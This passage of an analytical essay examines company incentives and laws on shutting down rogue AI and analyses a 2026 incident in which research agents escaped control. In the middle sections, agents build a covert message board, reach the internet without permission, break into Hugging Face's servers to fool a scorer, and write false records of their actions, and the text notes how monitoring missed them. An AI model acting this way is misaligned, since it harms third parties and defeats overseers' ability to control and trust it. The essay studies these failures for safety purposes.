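The company loses $60 million even if it ignores its customers' losses, so b in the earlier model is 2. If withdrawal would avert $500 million of harm in a dangerous case, the social threshold is 6%. But a company that expected to bear only a tenth of that harm would save itself $50 million by withdrawing the model, which is less than the $60 million it would lose, so it would not withdraw the model even if it were certain of the danger.

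The share of the harm a company would bear depends on lawsuits, new regulation and damage to its reputation. If these made it bear 60% of the harm, its threshold for shutting down would fall to 20%. The incentive to shut down is weaker for very large disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the damage.

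This also explains why a company might sincerely support a law requiring something it wouldn't do alone. If every company had to withdraw its models under the same conditions, less of the lost profit would go to rivals.

### The shutdown requirement in SB 1047

California came closest to requiring AI companies to be able to shut their models down. SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the capability to shut it down promptly and fully, and write down the conditions for a shutdown.

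The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that this "kill switch" would harm open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might delete. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then wrote in August 2024 that the benefits of the revised bill probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill.

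Wiener amended the bill to cover only models under the developer's control. An early version could be read as covering every copy of a model, including those that strangers had downloaded. He also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, which is a sensible way to make them count containment costs. Another amendment limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

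The narrower shutdown requirement was much fairer to open-source developers, but it left out the hardest cases, in which a rogue AI has copied itself onto other people's machines and is no longer under its developer's control. A separate provision would have partly covered these cases by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using. But it applied only to customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, so it would have missed agents spread across thousands of small accounts.

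Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He didn't single out the shutdown requirement. The companies got the result they wanted, but we can't tell from his letter how much their lobbying contributed.

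### What replaced it

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and contains no general duty to build a shutdown capability. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they will respond to critical incidents. They must also report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

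Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which would hardly influence a company deciding whether to give up $60 million in profit. But the law does let California fine companies that break their own frameworks, so the state could enforce a company's promise to withdraw a model under stated conditions. A company that wants to avoid that risk can make its framework vaguer.

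New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This might have obliged a company to withhold or withdraw a dangerous model, though the bill didn't require a shutdown switch. Technology companies and investors objected that it was too burdensome and would add to a patchwork of state laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the agreement but still asked for a federal law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report serious incidents.

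Both states have therefore moved from regulating what companies must be able to do or must not deploy to regulating what they must disclose. Incident reports could still raise k by making ignored dangers easier to trace, but they don't give anyone the power to switch a model off.

### Federal pre-emption and cloud customers

A federal law could override these state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years. Supporters, including many technology companies and investors, said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, partly because Congress had offered no federal standard to replace the state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

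President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House (2026) later proposed a national framework under which Congress would override many state rules, but Congress had not enacted it by July 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz criticizes a draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in October. He thinks it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

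Federal pre-emption could help containment if it gave a single agency the power to order a shutdown, since that agency could act faster than fifty states with different procedures. The danger is removing the state rules without creating that power. Amodei now says the government should be able to block both the release of a model and its use inside a company if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this despite many disagreements with him. It is unusual for a chief executive to ask for government power over his own company's products. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, and the details would determine whether anyone could use it in an emergency.

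Identity checks for cloud customers get less attention than shutdown rules but might matter as much, because responders can contain agents more precisely if they know who is renting each server. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained powerful models that could be used in cyberattacks. Trade groups replied that the checks would be expensive and intrusive, that criminals would get past them with stolen identities, and that honest foreign customers would switch to foreign providers.

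The proposal already let providers with a strong programme against abuse apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The department did not issue a final rule before the Biden administration ended, and apparently has not issued one since. Some of the industry's objections were reasonable, since an agent with a stolen American identity might pass as a domestic customer. The industry was also not united on the principle. In 2023 Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, had recommended that companies providing powerful AI know who their customers are, and that AI controlling critical infrastructure have "safety brakes".

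### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, their executives and their investors also funded super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the committees backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First, which supported regulation.

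Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed the federal election records. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises his main figures:

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Both networks, in the primaries | $50.7 million |
| Of which for or against one candidate, Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future, on general election races by 26 October | $7.4 million |
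| Leading the Future, cash still in hand | $34 million |

Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York and lost the Democratic primary in June. The two sides spent 42% of their primary money on him. Other legislators could reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI bill is politically risky, although nobody knows whether Bores would have won without that spending. He said the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

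The networks were more cautious after the primaries, with only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending going to contested general election races. Sledge also found that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The general election went badly for the industry. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the campaign against regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million. It finds that their candidates won every safe race, but most of the money spent in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

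The money may have had effects that election results don't show, such as a lawmaker quietly dropping a bill to avoid becoming the next target. But the money also provoked opposition, and the spending concerned AI regulation in general, so these totals don't show that any donor cared specifically about shutdowns.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have independent board members oversee all of this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally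 binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The companies later agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
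| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

No deadline says when the auditors must finish their work.

The Accord does not explicitly require companies to shut anything down. Its text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes at length, requires companies to make sure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and to "remediate" any problems. The company chooses how to remediate a problem, and it could fix the software while the model keeps running instead of shutting the model down.

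The administration's AI task force went slightly further in October. It told companies to report rogue behaviour and remediate it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This directive is closer to a containment duty because it concerns actual incidents and sets a deadline, but it still doesn't define remediation.

The Accord could still make companies less likely to under-respond, because an auditor's report on ignored warnings would make blame easier to trace. But this works only if the auditors examine how the company handled real incidents and someone outside the company eventually reads their findings.

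### Anthropic's six-week delay

Some companies do give up commercial advantages for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. In his most recent example, Anthropic postponed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. According to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), no incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

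Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who reports the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress towards better models presumably does too. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that keeping this wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

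Anthropic seems to have given up six weeks to gain two or three days, which makes the delay look like a poor choice. Any containment decision may look much the same to a board or a shareholder, who can see the length of the delay but has only a modeled estimate of the benefit.

But the two figures measure different things. Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the six weeks, and if its research has lost only a few days, its lead may not have shrunk by much more than that. It could still lose customers because of the later release, so the commercial loss might well be larger than the loss of technical progress. More importantly, the forecast excludes any benefit from better security, such as a lower chance that somebody steals the weights or that the model copies itself to outside computers, even though postponement was not the main purpose.

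That missing benefit could easily be the larger one. Suppose the delay costs $500 million, an invented figure. If it cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point, the expected savings cover the cost. Anyone looking back is unlikely to be able to tell whether it did, so Anthropic and its critics could go on disagreeing about whether the delay was prudent or futile.

The case is also weaker evidence about shutdowns than it seems. Customers lost nothing they were already using, no bystanders were affected, and Anthropic could choose the timing and take credit for the decision. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. His position suits Anthropic's commercial interests, but that doesn't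 make it wrong. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

### Pressure in a particular incident

A company can lobby against a law such as SB 1047 because it dislikes the penalties and still switch off a dangerous agent within minutes. To show pressure against containment, researchers would need evidence such as a sales manager asking the safety team not to cut off a large customer, or an executive calling an official to prevent a shutdown order. No such case involving a rogue AI is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that such pressure doesn't occur, because these conversations are private and there have been few incidents in which containment would have been expensive for a company.

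Evidence from ordinary products is mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the model had started flattering users and agreeing with almost anything they said. Before the release, some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead, partly because users in trials had liked it. Commercial signals therefore helped a bad update get released but didn't prevent a quick reversal, which was easy because the previous version was ready to restore.

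The clearest evidence about suspending accounts concerns human fraudsters. In November 2025, Reuters reported that, according to internal documents, Meta banned suspected scam advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged them more for ads when it was less certain. According to one document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue. The documents also put Meta's income from the legally riskiest scam ads at $3.5 billion every six months, compared with possible fines of up to $1 billion. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture and that the 0.15% figure was a projection rather than a hard limit.

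If the reports are accurate, Meta's threshold and budget are an example of a low k inside a company. They protected scammers in general, so nobody had to lobby for a particular one. A cloud provider could treat accounts run by rogue agents the same way, especially if the agents paid their bills. But Meta earned money directly from the scams, whereas agents running on stolen computing power would cost a provider money.

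Aviation has a documented case of direct company pressure. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. Two days later, as other countries grounded the plane, Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to assure him it was safe. The next day, Trump announced that the US was grounding it too.

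The call achieved very little once the danger was obvious. The more harmful decision came after the first crash, when the regulator had a frightening estimate but a second disaster had not yet happened, and that decision need not have involved a call to the president. If rogue AI follows the same pattern, investigators who look only for dramatic interventions like the call will miss most of the influence of commercial interests. They should also look at the thresholds and spending limits that companies set beforehand, and at who approved them. The auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire could request those documents, although the Accord doesn't specifically require them to.

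## How have responders acted when AI agents escaped control?

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that catching an AI trying to escape might not persuade its developer to withdraw it. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* repeats the claim and adds that a developer could sometimes be right to keep using such a model, for example if it helped reduce a greater risk from other AI systems. The incidents of 2026 allow a first test of Shlegeris's argument. OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face within days of discovering what it had done, which counts against the argument. But OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble almost eight weeks earlier, and no customer was using that model.

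### Eight weeks of warnings

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended many of the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some agents that could not finish their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and the notes grew into a shared message board. By 26 May agents had also gained internet access.

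The table draws on two documents OpenAI published on 26 August, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What staff knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Let the training continue |
| 27 June | Agents were probing the research network during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
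| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service, which had crashed | Took the service offline, revoked passwords and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | Responders had finished the clean-up | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool had flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
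| 20 July | OpenAI's own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and cut network access |
| 21 July | The link was clear | Disclosed it publicly |

Responders probably had their best chance to prevent the attack on 27 June. The alarm worked, and they correctly traced the activity to a test in which agents were using the package service as an improvised message board. But they let the test continue, and a week later the agents' activity overloaded the service.

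On 5 July responders found a serious break-in and repaired the weaknesses they could see. But their leaders didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, so they treated the episode as a security flaw to patch. The agents came from a model that had trained while the message board was available, and by 8 July they had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied some private data. Hugging Face's security team, with help from its own AI agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it. The attack was also weakening on its own, because many of the OpenAI agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons outside investigators couldn't determine. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue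 AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on whether it was at fault. In the technical report, the company says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the shorter account it says they "should have".

### What the outside investigators could examine

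OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Those that did had usually received a task that was unintentionally impossible.

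The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI (2026) first said the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for information that might help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

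The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators say that, apart from redactions they flagged, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting choices were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

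OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the incidents during training in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. So we have independent evidence of what the agents did during the attack, but only OpenAI's account of why people didn't stop them sooner. The company has not explained what the on-call staff considered on 27 June.

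### The shutdown and the pause

Once OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, it quickly blocked the test throughout the company and cut the research machines' access to the internet. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, and they locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. But staff found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July. Responders searching other people's computers will probably miss more copies than a company searching its own.

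OpenAI also slowed the development of its commercial models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI slowed down partly because of the attack and partly because it had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in its safety policy.

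OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts thought the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. Customers had access to OpenAI's products throughout.

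OpenAI gave only general conditions for restarting the largest run. It wanted to assess the models' behaviour in smaller runs, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence that the models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. It published no measurable standard and didn't ask any outside body to approve the restart.

In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company barred internet access, had teams of its own agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environments. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. It isn't clear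 whether the restart included the large run that was on hold in August.

Outsiders could not fully check the repairs. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood reported several vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier that year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

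In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the August pause a positive sign and argued that its exact length mattered less than whether companies took enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios doubted that market pressure would let them. The September pause is some evidence that OpenAI had become willing to stop work over less serious incidents. In May and June, staff had let work continue despite signs of unauthorised internet access and probing of the network, but in September the company halted its most advanced training over limited internet access.

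### A weak test of Shlegeris's argument

The model that OpenAI withdrew was a research prototype, so OpenAI lost no sales by withdrawing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part in the attack, and OpenAI kept selling it. Another internal model, from the same family as Astra, broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI delayed some of Astra's training but has since released it.

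Shlegeris would predict all of this, but a company that weighed everyone's interests equally might have made the same choices. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test ran without many of the safeguards in customers' versions. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also trained Astra differently from the model that attacked OpenAI's systems. These are good reasons not to treat every related model as equally dangerous, although they come from the company that profits from the models.

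The agents were also trying to get a better test score when they broke out, not to escape in the sense that most worried Shlegeris. Nothing in the published evidence suggests that they were trying to survive outside OpenAI. A developer that caught its bestselling model trying hard to copy itself elsewhere would face a much harder choice than OpenAI did in July.

### The Medicare breach and other late discoveries

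In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

The known scale of the problem grew as OpenAI searched its records. On 28 July the company said its review was finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed passwords on other services. BNN Bloomberg reports that by 23 October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The two statements cover different kinds of activity, so they don't measure growth exactly, but the first would have given outsiders a poor idea of how many organisations were affected.

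The three-month delay could mean that OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare breach or slow to disclose it. OpenAI probably didn't know about the breach for at least the first few weeks, since it began its broad review only after the Hugging Face incident. The public record doesn't show when it found out, so we can't tell how much of the remaining time it spent checking the facts and how much, if any, was due to reluctance to admit them. Only reluctance would be evidence that the company's interests slowed the response.

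Late notice can weaken containment, whatever the reason for the delay. An organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't change its passwords or find out what the agents copied. Telling the organisation harms no bystanders, so sympathy for innocent customers can't explain a delay. The company giving notice mainly faces embarrassment and possible legal trouble.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident much faster, one day after making the connection. But it had less choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and its investigators had found traces that pointed to OpenAI. Admitting such an incident may also help a developer commercially, since customers who are impressed by a model's capabilities may partly forgive its developer for losing control of it. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called OpenAI's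 announcement publicity first and an apology second.

### Why OpenAI didn't stop sooner

Responders made mistakes before 19 July for several reasons. In May one team saw what was happening, but the information did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. On 27 June responders had most of the relevant facts but misjudged them, perhaps because hacking looks normal during a hacking test. On 5 July they repaired the package service without asking what the agents would try next. From 8 July nobody was watching the agents closely enough to see them regain internet access.

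Reluctance to hurt bystanders explains almost none of this, because ending the test would only have wasted some of OpenAI's computing time and delayed a few researchers. No customer would have noticed.

A low share of credit for averted harm (k) doesn't explain much either, because OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop the test. Suppose stopping it for two weeks would have cost $1 million, an invented figure, and would certainly have prevented the attack. The investigation later used $4 million to $15 million of computing. Even if OpenAI cared only about that expense, stopping was worthwhile if the probability of such an incident was above 25% on the low estimate, or about 7% on the high one. The delays to its commercial models probably cost far more, which would lower the threshold further.

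The most likely explanation is that staff greatly underestimated the probability of serious harm. In the earlier model, this probability was known, but a responder who weighs everything fairly will still do too little if they estimate a 20% chance of harm at 1%. Better monitoring and clearer responsibility might correct that mistake, but more gratitude for prevention would not. OpenAI has since set rules on who can stop a run, and it expects staff to pause the activity that triggered the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

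Commercial interests may still have contributed indirectly by affecting what the company chose to monitor. OpenAI already had systems that monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not use them on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail. Monitoring alone would not have been enough, since staff received a correct warning on 27 June and let the test continue.

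Monitoring is also a form of prevention, so a company pays for it before knowing whether it will find anything. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was a reasonable use of a limited budget but left out the test that went wrong. Nothing published so far shows that managers rejected wider monitoring to save money or that anyone pressed the on-call staff to keep the test running. Investigators would need internal messages and budgets to find out, and the outside inquiry did not cover these.

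### If stopping had cut off millions of customers

The Hugging Face incident is a poor guide to cases in which containment hurts many people, because bias matters much less when stopping is cheap. Suppose that stopping would avert $1 billion of harm if the danger were real. Ending an internal test for $1 million is then worthwhile for society at any probability above 0.1%. Now suppose that the agents are running inside a product, and that withdrawing it for two weeks would cost 10 million customers $2 a day each:

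10 million × $2 × 14 days = $280 million.

The social threshold is then 28%. With b at 1 and k at 0.1, as before, the responder's own threshold is ten times higher in both cases. For the test it is 1%, so even a badly biased responder would stop once it took the danger seriously. For the product it is 280%, so no amount of evidence would make the responder stop.

OpenAI could have taken cheaper measures than withdrawing a whole product, such as switching off the agents' internet access or moving customers to an older model. If a partial measure cost a tenth as much and worked equally well, the responder's threshold would fall to 28%. But customers who relied on the missing feature would complain immediately, and managers might want much stronger evidence than the security team had on 20 July, when it had known about the link to Hugging Face for only hours.

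On the other hand, OpenAI would probably have recognised the danger sooner if the incident had happened in a popular product. It tested one of its products' safety systems on records of the attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Customers might also have reported strange behaviour. An incident in a popular product may therefore be easier to detect but harder to stop than one in a laboratory, so the speed of OpenAI's shutdown in July is weak evidence of how it would handle such a case.

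### A last clear warning?

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, so did the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which urged the US government to act before the next incident became a disaster. The Center expects more escapes because AI is improving much faster than computer security. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

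Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, went further in a personal essay. She compared the attack with cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents found ways to pass tests they should have failed. In her view, the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from that cheating to an AI takeover, which she thinks could begin with agents gaining control of an AI company. She expected that within about six months, agents could keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside such a company. She doubted that there would be another warning as clear, because later groups of agents might hide their tracks better and companies might conceal what they found.

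Critics of the word "rogue", such as Buckley and Miner, saw the incident as an ordinary security failure. Some commentators added that the result was predictable, since OpenAI had given very persistent agents impossible tasks and a shared service they could use to communicate. This is a fair account of the causes, and it suggests practical remedies. But a predictable failure can still be serious, especially if other companies are running similar agents.

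The evidence so far is mixed on whether ordinary security will be enough. Adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions brought a hundredfold improvement, which suggests that fairly simple measures can help a lot. But the July clean-up delayed the agents by only a day or so, because they found previously unknown flaws. When OpenAI tested its rebuilt defences in the autumn, its own agents found more.

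Cotra's claim about visibility seems harder to dismiss. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but staff still needed almost eight weeks to understand what was happening. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they checked contained false records of what an agent had done. These were all small, and the agents apparently meant them for the scorer, but the same technique could mislead a human investigator.

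Her prediction that no equally clear warning will follow is more doubtful. Since August, OpenAI has disclosed the September escape and many older cases, so the public is still getting warnings, although none has matched the Hugging Face attack in scale. OpenAI also caught the September escape and paused its training, which suggests that at least one responder learned something from what happened in July. But disclosed cases can't settle the question, because they would not include a rogue deployment that nobody had found. The six months she allowed for agents to become capable of a rogue deployment end in late February 2027.

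## Could public fear cause over-response instead?

OpenAI's staff let the agents run in June 2026 because they underestimated the danger. After a frightening incident, voters and officials could make the opposite mistake and shut down far too much. The cases for over-response and under-response both start from the observation that people react to harm they can picture, but they differ on which harm people will picture.

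### Availability cascades and probability neglect

People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how this habit can lead to an availability cascade, in which public concern reinforces itself. A vivid story makes a danger seem likely, so people talk about it, which makes it seem even more likely to those who hear them. Some join in because they assume that so many others must know something, while others keep quiet about their doubts to avoid looking callous. Activists, journalists and companies can start a cascade deliberately, and politicians then face pressure to act on a risk that nobody has measured.

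Kuran and Sunstein accept that some of these campaigns usefully draw attention to real dangers. The same social pressure could also hide a danger if people who worry about it stay quiet because they expect others to laugh at them.

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, adds a second mechanism. When a possible harm arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment with hypothetical payments by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants would typically have paid $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the harm was losing $20, they would have paid $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance.

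Suppose the rogue agents in the cloud provider example have a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a frightened public demands the response that a 20% chance would justify. Containment then costs $20 million and prevents only $5 million of harm on average. The same pressure would lead to the right decision if the chance really were 20%, so probability neglect does the most damage when serious harm is least likely.

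Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues disputed this picture of the public in 2006, arguing that people's fears follow their cultural values, so disagreements about risk are often disagreements about how to live. Some of the standard examples are also contested. Apple growers stopped using the pesticide Alar in 1989 after a television report caused a panic, and Sunstein treats the episode as evidence of probability neglect. But the US Environmental Protection Agency was already taking steps against Alar and regarded it as a probable cause of cancer.

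Fear is unpleasant and changes how people live. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) argues that governments should reduce even unjustified fear when the benefits exceed the costs. At a 2% probability, containment in the example would cost $20 million and avert $10 million of expected harm, which looks like over-response. But if 10 million people each valued the reassurance at $2, containment would be worthwhile. However, counting reassurance as a benefit rewards whoever frightened people in the first place.

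### Road deaths after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that about 350 extra people died on the roads in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. He later estimated about 1,500 extra road deaths in the twelve months after the attacks.

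Other researchers disagree about the number and the cause. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2009) allowed for weather, road conditions and existing trends, and concluded that the attacks may have led to as many as 2,300 road deaths. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) found little evidence that people drove more nationwide, but did find more deaths in the Northeast, along with more offences involving drink and drugs. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. The estimates vary partly because the effect is small compared with the usual toll. About 10,500 people died on American roads in a typical quarter, so 350 extra deaths is a rise of about 3%.

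If Su and colleagues are right, fear still caused deaths, but not by making people choose a more dangerous way to travel. Some travellers may also have avoided airports because of the new security queues. I think avoiding planes probably led to some deaths, though the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Governments can make similar mistakes on a larger scale. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) used hourly power plant records to estimate what would have happened without the phase-out. They found that mostly coal plants and imported electricity replaced the lost nuclear power. They estimated the cost to society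 at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from burning more fossil fuels shortened people's lives.

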